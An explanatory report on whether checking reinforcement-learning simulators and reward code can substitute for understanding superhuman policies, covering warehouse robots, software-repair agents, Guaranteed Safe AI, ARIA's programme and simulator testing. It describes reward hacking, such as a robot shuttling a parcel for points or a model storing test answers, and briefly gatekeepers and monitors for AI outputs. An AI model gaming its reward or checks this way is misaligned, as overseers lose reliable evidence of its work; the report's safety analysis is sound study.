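# Can Verifying the Training Environment Replace Understanding a Superhuman Policy?

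## Policies, simulators and reward code

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, other code scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that it repeats more often whatever scored well. The method has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go, and AI companies use it to teach language models to repair software or work with spreadsheets. Researchers call the trained program's decision rule a policy. It is stored in a neural network as millions or billions of numbers set by the training algorithm, and reading those numbers does not show a person what the program will do next. But the simulator in which the program trained and the code that scored it are usually ordinary programs that people wrote and can inspect. One proposal for policies that outperform every human, and whose decisions people can no longer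 judge directly, is therefore to check the simulator and the scoring code and base confidence in the policy on those checks.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants a robot to fetch parcels in a warehouse. Its engineers write a simulated warehouse, let a simulated robot drive around it for millions of steps, and award one point for each parcel that reaches the packing station. When the scores stop rising, they load the trained policy into a real robot.

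At any moment the warehouse is in some state $s$, which records everything that matters for what happens next: where the robot stands, which way it faces, where the parcels lie, which of them customers have ordered. The policy chooses an action $a$. In the simulated warehouse that *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes, the possible actions are moving forward, turning, and loading or unloading a shelf. A robot there does not receive the whole state. It receives an observation, in this case information about a 3×3 patch of squares. (The formulas below ignore the difference between state and observation, as introductory treatments often do.)

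The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. If the wheels slip one time in twenty, "forward" in a clear aisle moves the robot one square with probability 0.95 and leaves it in place with probability 0.05. The simulator is the program that computes this next state. It need not reproduce everything in a real warehouse. The simulator in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) tracks storage bins, the capacity of each station and the differing abilities of people and robots, but deliberately leaves out low-level physical detail.

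The reward function $R(s, a, s')$ assigns a number to each transition, and the reward code is the program that computes this number. For the parcel robot, the reward is 1 when a parcel arrives at the packing station and 0 at every other step. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same scheme in a simulated warehouse, with shelves instead of parcels.

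A delivery now is usually worth more than a delivery later, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, expresses by how much. If $r_1, r_2, r_3, \dots$ are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A robot has two parcels to deliver, a near one that takes three steps and a far one that takes seven. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fetching the near parcel first leads to deliveries at steps 3 and 10, for a return of $0.9^2 + 0.9^9 \approx 1.20$. Fetching the far parcel first leads to deliveries at steps 7 and 10, for a return of $0.9^6 + 0.9^9 \approx 0.92$. With $\gamma = 1$, both orders give a return of 2.

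The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, the return averaged over everything that varies between runs: slipping wheels, the order in which parcels arrive, and any randomness in the policy.

A Markov decision process is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$ containing the set of states, the set of actions and the other ingredients. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the definition in this form, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives nearly the same one. The tuple defines the problem but does not include the policy, which is an attempt to solve that problem.

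Sutton and Barto's chapter also defines the boundary between the agent, meaning the learner and decision maker, and the environment. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as environment, including even the robot's own motors and sensors. The computation of the reward counts too, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. "Environment" therefore covers the simulator, the tasks (which warehouse layout, which orders) and the reward code.

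All of this exists as code. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used programming interface in which an environment consists mainly of two functions. The `reset` function draws a starting state and returns the first observation. The `step` function takes an action, computes the next state, and returns a new observation and the reward. Training is a very long series of calls to `step`, which is the only way to move the simulation forward. Whatever the policy learns about warehouses in such training comes through that function.

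Policies trained in simulation can transfer to physical robots. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small teams of robots entirely in simulation on eight tasks, including a warehouse task scored by the number of deliveries, and then ran the policies on physical robots. They report simulated results averaged over five trained policies per algorithm, with 100 episodes (complete runs of the task) for each policy. In the warehouse task, the better algorithms averaged about 1.7 deliveries per episode in simulation.

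### What "superhuman" measures

Calling a policy "superhuman" is also a claim about averages. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four senses of the word: better than the average person at a task, better than the average expert, better than any person, or better than humanity's collective ability. The third sense is the relevant one here, and it means that the policy's average result is better than any person's. Supporting that claim requires measuring human performance too. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) makes this point about programs that label images and text, where people often supply the answers that count as correct.

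Superhuman performance is easy to measure in board games, because people can play against the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call the program ELF OpenGo superhuman because it won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. If the games were independent, 20 straight wins show with 95% confidence that the program wins at least 86% of such games. They show little about what it does in a position that turns up once in ten thousand games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) makes the same distinction between average-case play, at which Go programs far exceed people, and worst-case play. A parcel robot that delivers 60 parcels an hour, except for one hour in every 1,000 when it blocks the main aisle and delivers none, averages 59.94 parcels an hour. By that average, the robot is superhuman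 if the best human driver delivers 50 an hour.

Knowing that a policy wins on average is different from knowing whether a given move was good. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the difficulty in terms of chess: anybody can see whether the program won, but for individual moves humans cannot determine the right answer. The reason lies in the definitions above. The worth of an action is the expected return after taking it and then following the policy to the end,

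$$q_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s, a],$$

and so it depends on everything the policy will do afterwards. A person who assesses the move has to imagine the continuation, and imagines the one that a human would play.

The best-known case is from March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time, by four games to one. Move 37 of the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recounts in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the program's engineers investigated the move and put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. According to Google DeepMind (2026), professionals at first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

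Ten years of practice with such programs have not closed the gap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a freely available Go program, with a head start of two stones. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reported that Shin trains with AI for more than ten hours a day and that 37.5% of Shin's moves match the programs' suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%, so even Shin departs from their suggestions on most moves. Shin lost the first game and said afterwards that KataGo's third move had been completely unexpected and had made all the preparation useless. Shin then won the other two games, as *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reported. Because Shin had a head start, the results help measure the size of KataGo's advantage but don't cast doubt on it.

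A strange move may also be bad. Fluri and colleagues found a position from a master-level chess game in which Leela Chess Zero, another superhuman program, recommended a rook move that allowed the opponent a mating attack. After the move was made, the program's estimate of its side's winning chances fell from 68% to 0%. Other strange moves are reward hacking, in which a program obtains high reward without doing the task as intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put Move 37 on the same spectrum as reward hacking and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. When the parcel robot drives past the nearest parcel, it may be planning ahead, making a mistake or exploiting its reward.

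### A language model that repairs software

The same definitions apply to language models. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model with 72 billion parameters was trained to fix faults in Python programs. Each task begins with a written report of a fault and a copy of the faulty program. The model works inside a container, an isolated package that holds an operating system, files and tools and behaves like a small separate computer. The model issues a command, the container executes it, and the model receives the printed output. When the model submits its patch (the proposed change to the code), a test suite runs. The reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise.

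| Part | Parcel robot | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| State $s$ | positions of robot and parcels, open orders | files, source code, running processes |
| Observation | nearby squares | the complaint, then the output of each command |
| Action $a$ | forward, turn, load, unload | a command, such as opening or editing a file |
| Transition function $P$ | simulated movement | the container executing the command |
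| Reward function $R$ | 1 per parcel delivered | 1 if the final patch passes the tests, else 0 |
| Return $G$ | discounted count of deliveries | the single reward at the end |
| Policy $\pi$ | neural network that picks moves | language model that writes commands |

In the training run by Golubev and colleagues, the tests are the only source of the training signal, apart from a penalty for attempts that run too long. The model makes ten attempts at each task, and each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the ten, divided by their standard deviation. If two attempts pass with a reward of 1 and eight fail with a reward of 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.2)/0.4 = 2$ and each failing one $(0 - 0.2)/0.4 = -0.5$. The algorithm raises the probability of what the model wrote in the passing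 attempts and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failing ones. Every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless command in a passing attempt gets as much credit as the edit that fixed the fault. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

This is still the ordinary way to describe the problem. *SWE-OPD* (2026) treats software repair as a series of decisions in an environment that executes commands, and counts a task as resolved only if every required test passes. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, and found the same pattern well beyond bug-fixing. One typical product is an imitation spreadsheet program with a grader that compares the model's table with a reference solution. Some graders are unit tests (small programs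 that each check one behaviour of the code), and others are language models that mark the work against a list of criteria. The industry uses "environment" and "task" loosely, and Barber and Denain count the grader as part of the task. This report follows the older usage, in which the reward code is part of the environment.

Engineers can replace the simulator and the reward code independently. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces containers, which are slow and costly to run by the thousand, with a trained model that predicts what executing a command would have returned. A second trained model replaces the tests and assigns the final reward. The training loop stays the same, but much of the environment now consists of neural networks, so an inspector has to examine learned weights instead of a container and a test suite.

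### Four things to check

Someone who wants grounds for trusting the parcel robot, or the model that repairs software, can examine four different objects.

Engineers can ask whether the environment's simulator and reward code meet their specifications (verification) and whether those specifications fit the real warehouse and the company's intentions (validation). Passing both checks would establish that the environment behaves as its designers intended, so a high return in training would measure what they meant it to measure.

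Or they can leave the training aside and check each output, such as a route through the aisles or a patch, before anybody acts on it. A successful check would show that the particular output is correct, or at least acceptable. The same test suite can be involved in checking both outputs and the environment. Running it on a patch that a trained model has just written checks an output, whereas asking whether it would also pass a wrong patch checks the environment.

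A policy's behaviour is what it does across many situations. Testers choose the situations, run the policy in them and record the results. They may deliberately include awkward cases, such as a blocked aisle or two robots meeting head-on. A successful check would establish that the policy meets a stated standard in the situations tested. If the testers drew those situations at random, it would also establish roughly how often the policy would fail in others from the same source.

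A policy's internals are the numbers in its neural network and the intermediate results it computes between observation and action. A successful check of them would establish why the policy acts as it does, well enough to predict its actions in untried situations, which amounts to understanding the policy.

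## The argument for checking the environment instead of the policy

A company that checks only the environment never examines the parcel robot's routes or the numbers in its network. Its confidence in the robot has to rest on an argument that leads from the simulator and the reward code to the policy. The argument has four premises:

1. Simulator premise: the simulator does what it should.
2. Reward premise: the reward is high only when the policy does the task as intended.
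3. Training premise: training on that reward yields a policy that does well throughout the environment.
4. Transfer premise: what holds in the simulator also holds where the policy goes to work.

If all four are true, the company can trust the policy without understanding it.

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. If the simulated warehouse doesn't register a collision when two robots swap squares, the simulator premise is false, and the robots may learn to drive through each other in narrow aisles. If the reward code gives a point every time a parcel crosses the edge of the packing station, the reward premise is false, because a robot can collect points by carrying one parcel back and forth. Even with faultless code, a robot that rarely met a blocked aisle in training may never have learned to go around one. And a policy that works when wheels slip one time in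 twenty may fail on a newly polished floor where they slip one time in four.

Training raises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]$, an average over starting situations, but the training premise requires a good result from every starting situation. A rare failure, such as the robot blocking the main aisle for one hour in 1,000, barely lowers the average.

The simulator premise and the transfer premise are easy to confuse. The simulator premise concerns a program and what its designers intended, while the transfer premise concerns everything they left out or could not foresee. Comparing the simulator with measurements from the real building tests both premises, since a mismatch may come from a programming error or a deliberate simplification.

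Reading the code gives direct evidence about the simulator and the reward, but it does not show what policy the training algorithm produced from them or what the real warehouse floor is like. The conclusion needs all four premises. An engineer who is 90% sure of each can, in the worst case, be only 60% sure that all four are true, because four 10% chances of error can add up to 40%. If the errors are independent, the figure is $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

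### Why check the code at all

People write most environment code and can read it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well, and that the axioms of Euclidean geometry are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They treat whether a readable model of the environment is easier to build than a readable policy as an empirical question to be settled for each domain. Their comparison favours the environment only when it is ordinary code, and doesn't help with learned simulators such as the one in *SWE-World*.

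A check on the environment also remains valid when the policy changes. If the company retrains its robot every month, it has to test each new policy, but it has to check the simulator again only when the building or the code changes. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar argument about cost. Thorough testing has to be paid for in full for each new AI system, which tempts developers to skimp on it, whereas a good safety specification and a good verification method could be reused for later systems at a much lower marginal cost. Some cost would remain, because under their scheme every new system still has to pass verification.

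The alternatives to checking the environment are weak when the policy is superhuman. Professionals who watched Move 37 took it for a mistake, so grading moves by eye is unreliable, and researchers only partly understand the internals of large networks. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, does not work on these networks either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far larger than the proof tools can usefully handle.

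Tests of behaviour can miss failures that users soon find. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The analogy supports using a good model of the world rather than relying on trials alone, but engineers also apply the theory to each design, so it doesn't support checking the model without checking the bridge.

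Readable code also lets outsiders raise objections. A fire inspector may have no opinion on a robot's route but can see that the reward code has no penalty for blocking an emergency exit.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who favour checking the environment may be making any of three claims, and an objection can refute one without refuting the others.

The boldest claim is that checking the environment replaces understanding the policy. On this view, once the simulator and reward code have passed the check, nobody needs to ask why the policy acts as it does. The claim requires the check to establish all four premises. One policy that trained in a faultless environment and still failed badly would show that passing the check does not rule out such failures.

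A more cautious position holds that checking the environment is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a superhuman policy. This still rules out trusting a policy from an unchecked environment on any other grounds. But suppose a separate program proves, before the robot moves, that the next stretch of its route is free of collisions. The company could then rely on the robot not to collide, even if the policy was trained in a badly written simulator. Checking the environment is plausibly necessary only where nobody can check what the policy proposes, or where "environment" also covers the model of the warehouse that the separate program uses.

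The weakest claim is that the check is one piece of evidence. If 30% of policies from unchecked environments failed in use, compared with 10% from checked ones, the check would be very useful but would still leave a 10% failure rate for other methods to reduce. To refute this claim, a critic would have to show that policies from checked environments fail as often as those from unchecked ones. Its defenders need to estimate how much the check lowers the failure rate.

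### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-developed proposal in this area is Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework set out by Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They share the hope behind the replacement claim, that a guarantee can hold "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", but their approach does not rely on checking an environment alone.

The framework has three components. A world model describes how the world would change if the AI produced a particular output. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a numerical bound, to the effect that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the formal definition, a guaranteed safe system is a tuple

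$$\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$$

in which $\pi$ is the policy, $m$ the world model, $\psi$ the safety specification and $V_\psi$ the verifier. Where a simulator's transition function gives a single probability distribution over next states, a world model may give a whole set of them, which is a way to express ignorance about which one is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. For the parcel robot, $\psi(\pi, m)$ might be the probability that the robot hits nobody during a shift. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set, such as the values above 0.999.

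Both $\psi$ and $V_\psi$ take the policy as an input, so a correct world model cannot satisfy the definition by itself. Even if $m$ describes the real warehouse perfectly, a policy that slows down near people might have $\psi(\pi, m) = 0.9995$ and pass, while a faster policy, trained in the same simulator on the same reward, has 0.97 and fails.

The world model covers both the simulator premise and the transfer premise, because it has to describe the world as well as run as intended. The specification replaces the reward premise but covers less, since a robot that never moves would satisfy a rule against hitting people without doing anything useful. Instead of the training premise, that training has produced a good policy, the framework requires a proof about the policy or its output.

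Dalrymple and colleagues also state that their approach does not depend on how the AI system was produced. The verifier can pass a policy trained in a faulty simulator or reject one trained in a perfect simulator. Guaranteed Safe AI therefore does not support the claim that checking the *training* environment is necessary, or the claim that it is enough.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and tests that fill a template with random cases are level 3. At level 8 the tester knows how much of the space of situations remains uncovered, and at level 9 the verifier has a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A high average return in a simulator with randomised layouts comes closest to level 3. The paper grades world models separately, from 0 to 5. A learned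 black-box simulator is level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3.

A proof relative to a model is exposed to the model's errors, and a footnote in the paper gives a simple way to count the cost. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the policy meets the specification for $n$ steps, then the policy meets it in the real world with probability at least

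$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

A robot that makes one decision per second takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. With $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000, the formula guarantees only about a 5.6% chance of a safe shift. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 2.9 million. The true chance of a safe shift may be far higher than 5.6%, because most wrong predictions about a warehouse would do no harm, but this proof would not show it.

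### What the critics attack

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was developed and declined an offer to co-author it. The main objection in the talk is to the world model: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone now has to show that the model matches reality closely enough and that the verifier is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see the effort go directly into threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

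The talk's example is a proposal for DNA synthesis machines by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. As Hatfield-Dodds describes it, the machine would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which would require far more knowledge of biology than anyone has. Omohundro later answered that the machine would only have to prove that it makes nothing outside a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. That is much more feasible, but the people who write the list must still answer the hard question of which sequences are harmless, and a proof about the machine can be no better than their specification. The dispute is about this specification, which is the counterpart of the reward premise.

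Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* illustrates the point about world models with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, in a passage that Ammann (2025) quotes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed. They had no proof about the physical process of landing, or that a short circuit or a defective transistor would not make the software fail. They therefore had something like the simulator premise for their program, but nothing comparable for the transfer premise. Dickson adds that a proof about physical events would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and that any guarantees would at best cover short periods.

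Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, replies that a world model need not be exact as long as it is sound, meaning that all its predictions are true. The prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, for example, is imprecise but can be correct. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", which allows for everything that can happen and some things that cannot. For the warehouse, the model might assume that the wheels slip between 0% and 30% of the time, and the verifier would have to prove the robot safe across that range. Such a model does not need complete measurements of the starting conditions, so this answers that part of Dickson's objection.

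A sound model has to cover everything people might do, which can force a robot to be very cautious. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs one second and one metre to stop. If the model assumes that people walk at no more than 2 metres per second, the robot must keep three metres clear ahead of it. If the model allows for someone running at 8 metres per second, the distance is nine metres, and if people may step out from behind any shelf, the only policy that passes may be one that never moves the robot. A narrower model would let the robot work, but it would be false if someone ran. One reader asked Ammann how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In the same discussion, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models of this kind are feasible.

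Ammann offers Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot as evidence that a rough model can be good enough. The robot trained entirely in simulation, with three extra springs modeling the bat's soft rubber, and then beat most human players. This supports the transfer premise in one closed setting. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has a certified bound on the error from using springs. The robot's mistakes are also tolerable because they only lose it points.

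Ammann's other defence is to make the proof smaller. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the system and a simple, conservative one serves as a backup. The verifier has to show only that, over the next two steps or so, the system stays in states from which the simple controller can bring it back to safety. In the warehouse, the proof would cover a braking program and a few moments of driving instead of everything a superhuman policy might do in a shift. A monitor compares incoming observations with the world model's predictions and switches to the simple controller when they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee always depended on the world model being accurate, which is what the monitor checks. However, the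 monitor helps only if it detects the error while there is still time to brake.

The two sides hardly disagree about the networks themselves. Ammann largely accepts that nobody can prove much about the weights of a large model, but answers that the framework doesn't require it. In the alternative Omohundro describes, the AI may compute a solution in any way, but it must deliver a proof with the solution, and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. This reply avoids the training premise by relying on output checks, so someone who checks only the environment cannot use it.

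Both sides also accept that the method has limits. Ammann recommends it for domains with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and thinks it unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed domains to show that the method is feasible, but powerful near-future AI to show that it is important. On the evidence of this exchange, the critics are right about open settings, where a model broad enough to be sound may permit nothing useful, but Ammann has the better case for places like a fenced warehouse that no person enters. The same division applies to specifications. Ammann's proposal to forbid particular states instead of formalising human preferences works for "no robot in the fire exit" but much less well for "no harmful advice".

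An ordinary training simulator provides a weaker basis for a safety argument than the world models under dispute. It usually uses a single set of probabilities, chosen for realism and speed, and its designers did not build it to err on the side of caution. A simulator learned from data has a further problem, which Zou (2026) illustrates with a self-driving car in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that collisions are more frequent in poor visibility and predict well on that basis. But a safety argument depends on what happens to the car when visibility, sensing or the system's own capability changes, and a correlation in past data does not establish that. A new policy creates a similar difficulty because it may choose actions that are rare in the data.

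### The British programme changes course

Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant objected that the paper was less than a year old and that many already funded projects should serve as tests. Some of these belonged to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) described a plan to build a gatekeeper, an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits, and to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain. In April 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to work on quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

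ARIA abandoned the plan before the year ended. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said the agency had cancelled the strand that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann writes that the programme moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where ARIA's programme page lists eight projects totalling £22 million.

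None of the stated reasons is a technical failure, so the change of course does not prove the critics right, but it postpones the demonstration that would have been most informative about the transfer premise. In software, the gap between model and reality is narrower, because the program in the proof can be the program that runs. Ammann's plan cites seL4, a formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle in software has been labour, because the effort of proof grew steeply with the size of the program, and AI may remove that obstacle. Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proofs but expected the greatest difficulties earlier, in modelling and specification, so faster proof-writing does not answer that objection.

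If proofs take little effort to produce, people can also deploy something other than the neural network. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) proposes that powerful networks write ordinary programs with proofs of correctness, and that people run the programs. By November 2025, this succeeded in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, compared with 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The proof checker needs about 300 lines of Python, so people have to trust very little code. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such software where it works, but expects machine learning to stay ahead at the tasks it does best. For those tasks, the company would still have a policy that nobody understands.

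Proofs can improve the reward code too. Dalrymple suggested in the interview that AI companies train models to write programs with proofs that a small trusted checker accepts, and argued that the checker's feedback is much harder to exploit than a test suite's because a proof must cover all cases. A model that has to write a sorting function can pass ten tests by storing the ten answers, but it cannot prove that such a function sorts every list. The model can still exploit a careless specification. If the specification says only that the output must be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will accept the proof. Ammann anticipates this problem in the 2026 plan, which says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding tools that help people audit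 both.

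## How simulators are tested and what the tests miss

The simulator premise, that the simulator does what it should, is the easiest of the four to test, because engineers have the program and can run it as often as they like. There are also many faults to find. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) classifies 885 faults in the software of AI-driven robots and traces 657 of them to functions particular to such robots: perception, interaction, control and simulation. Simulation accounts for 230 of the 657, more than any other function.

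### Verification and validation

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, defines verification as determining whether a computational model accurately represents the underlying mathematical model and its solution. It defines validation as determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles call for both when a manufacturer relies on simulation. An engineer can verify a model using only the specification and the program, but validating it requires measurements of the real system. Validation also depends on the intended use, since a simulated warehouse may be accurate enough to predict deliveries per hour but not how close a robot comes to a person.

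Suppose the specification says that a robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared. From a speed of 2 metres per second it should stop after $v^2/2a = 1$ metre, and it does in the simulator, so the simulator passes verification. But the real robot, fully loaded, brakes at only 1 metre per second squared and needs 2 metres to stop, so the simulator fails validation. If a programmer mistypes the constant as 1, the simulator fails verification but matches every measurement of a loaded robot. It then passes validation by luck, and would fail if someone measured an empty robot.

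Two driving simulators can disagree about whether the same scenario is safe or unsafe, even when both work as designed. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared detailed simulators, which model sensors and vehicle physics, with simple ones, which give the driving software the true position of every object and move the car by a simplified steering rule. Across 592 scenarios run in both kinds, the verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. In a test where a slower car cuts in, searches in the simple simulator ran about 612 scenarios on average and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran 320 scenarios on average and found about 129 failures.

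The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the errors. Its text says the simple simulators mostly miss failures, but the precision and recall figures in a footnote imply that false alarms are more common. Sorokin and colleagues got firmer evidence by taking a sample of scenarios that the car had passed in the simple simulator and re-running them in the detailed one. One driving system failed 20% of these scenarios and the other failed 16%. This validation is indirect, because the detailed simulator stands in for reality.

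### Tests with a known answer

Unit tests suit cases where the engineer already knows the right output. For example, a unit test for the warehouse simulator might place a robot in front of a wall, command "forward", and check that the robot stays put and the collision count rises by one. Interface tests cover the boundary between the simulator and the policy. They call `reset` and `step` with legal and illegal values, and check that observations have the declared shape, rewards are finite numbers, and the simulator rejects an impossible starting state.

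Such tests find crude faults, which even widely used simulators have had. CARLA, an open-source simulator for developing automated driving, once shipped a Mustang that could not register a collision because its developers had not enabled collisions for the new model. A user noticed the fault, according to *We are releasing a patch fixing some of the issues of 0.8.3* (CARLA, 2018). A test that drove every car model into a wall would have found it. In *PHYFU* (2023), Xiao, Liu and Wang placed the palm of a robot arm below the ground in Brax, Google's physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes motion and contact), and the engine kept running without a warning. But unit tests cover only the situations their author thought of. The wall test would not reveal that a sensor misses bicycles struck by the corner of a bumper.

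A reproducibility check runs the simulator twice with the same starting state, random seed and actions, and compares all the numbers. A difference suggests that something other than the recorded inputs affected the run, such as two processes finishing in a different order or a value left over from an earlier run. CVC's *New version of CARLA released* (2021) announced full physics determinism in synchronous mode, in which CARLA waits for the driving software before each step. Yet *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that CARLA can behave differently on different runs of the same input. Both can be true because physics is only one component of the simulator. CARLA's changelog, *Releases*, records a later fix to a traffic manager that was not deterministic in one of its modes.

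A simulator that consistently ignores every crash passes a reproducibility check. The check is valuable mainly because it makes the results of other tests easier to interpret. If two identical runs match exactly, any difference that appears after an engineer changes one setting must come from that setting.

Physical laws let testers check a simulator even in situations where nobody has worked out the correct result in advance. Total momentum stays constant in a collision between free bodies, and kinetic energy cannot rise unless something supplies it. Xiao and colleagues found that Nimble, an engine developed at Stanford, applied each impulse twice when several objects collided at once, so velocities changed by twice the proper amount. They report that this doubled the system's total momentum, but a momentum check would not expose such a fault in every collision. If a 1 kg ball moving at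 2 metres per second hits an identical ball at rest, head-on and without energy loss, the first should stop and the second should leave at 2 metres per second. With both impulses doubled, the first bounces back at 2 metres per second and the second leaves at 4. Total momentum is still correct, but kinetic energy rises from 2 joules to 10. Testers should therefore check both quantities. Even then, they would miss a fault that lets two warehouse robots pass through each other, because the robots' momentum and energy would not change.

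### Tests without a known answer

Often nobody knows what a simulator's correct output is, so one way to test it is to run the same scene in two engines and look for differences. Xiao and colleagues considered this method but rejected it because engines legitimately differ. They may use different models of how a material deforms or different methods of stepping through time. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring with motion $\ddot{x} = -x$ can be simulated with a time step of 0.1. The implicit Euler method, a standard way to solve such equations, shrinks the swing by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1.01}$ at every step, leaving less than 1% of it after 1,000 steps. The symplectic Euler method, also standard, keeps the weight swinging. The results differ even though neither program contains a coding error. Comparing engines also can't reveal a mistake that both share.

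Metamorphic testing compares an engine's outputs before and after a change to the input. The tester knows how the change should affect the output, even without knowing the correct output. Rotating the whole warehouse by 90 degrees should leave the number of deliveries unchanged. Doubling every mass and every force should leave all paths unchanged. Renaming the robots should change nothing but the names. A failed test reveals a fault that depends on direction, scale or the order in which the program processes objects. Rotating the warehouse won't reveal a fault that is the same in every direction, such as letting robots swap squares in both north-south and east-west aisles.

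### The can that flew out of the basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods to study RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks used to score robot policies. In one run, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the policy. The benchmark's own scripted demonstrations sometimes failed in the same way, even though they have access to the exact position of every object.

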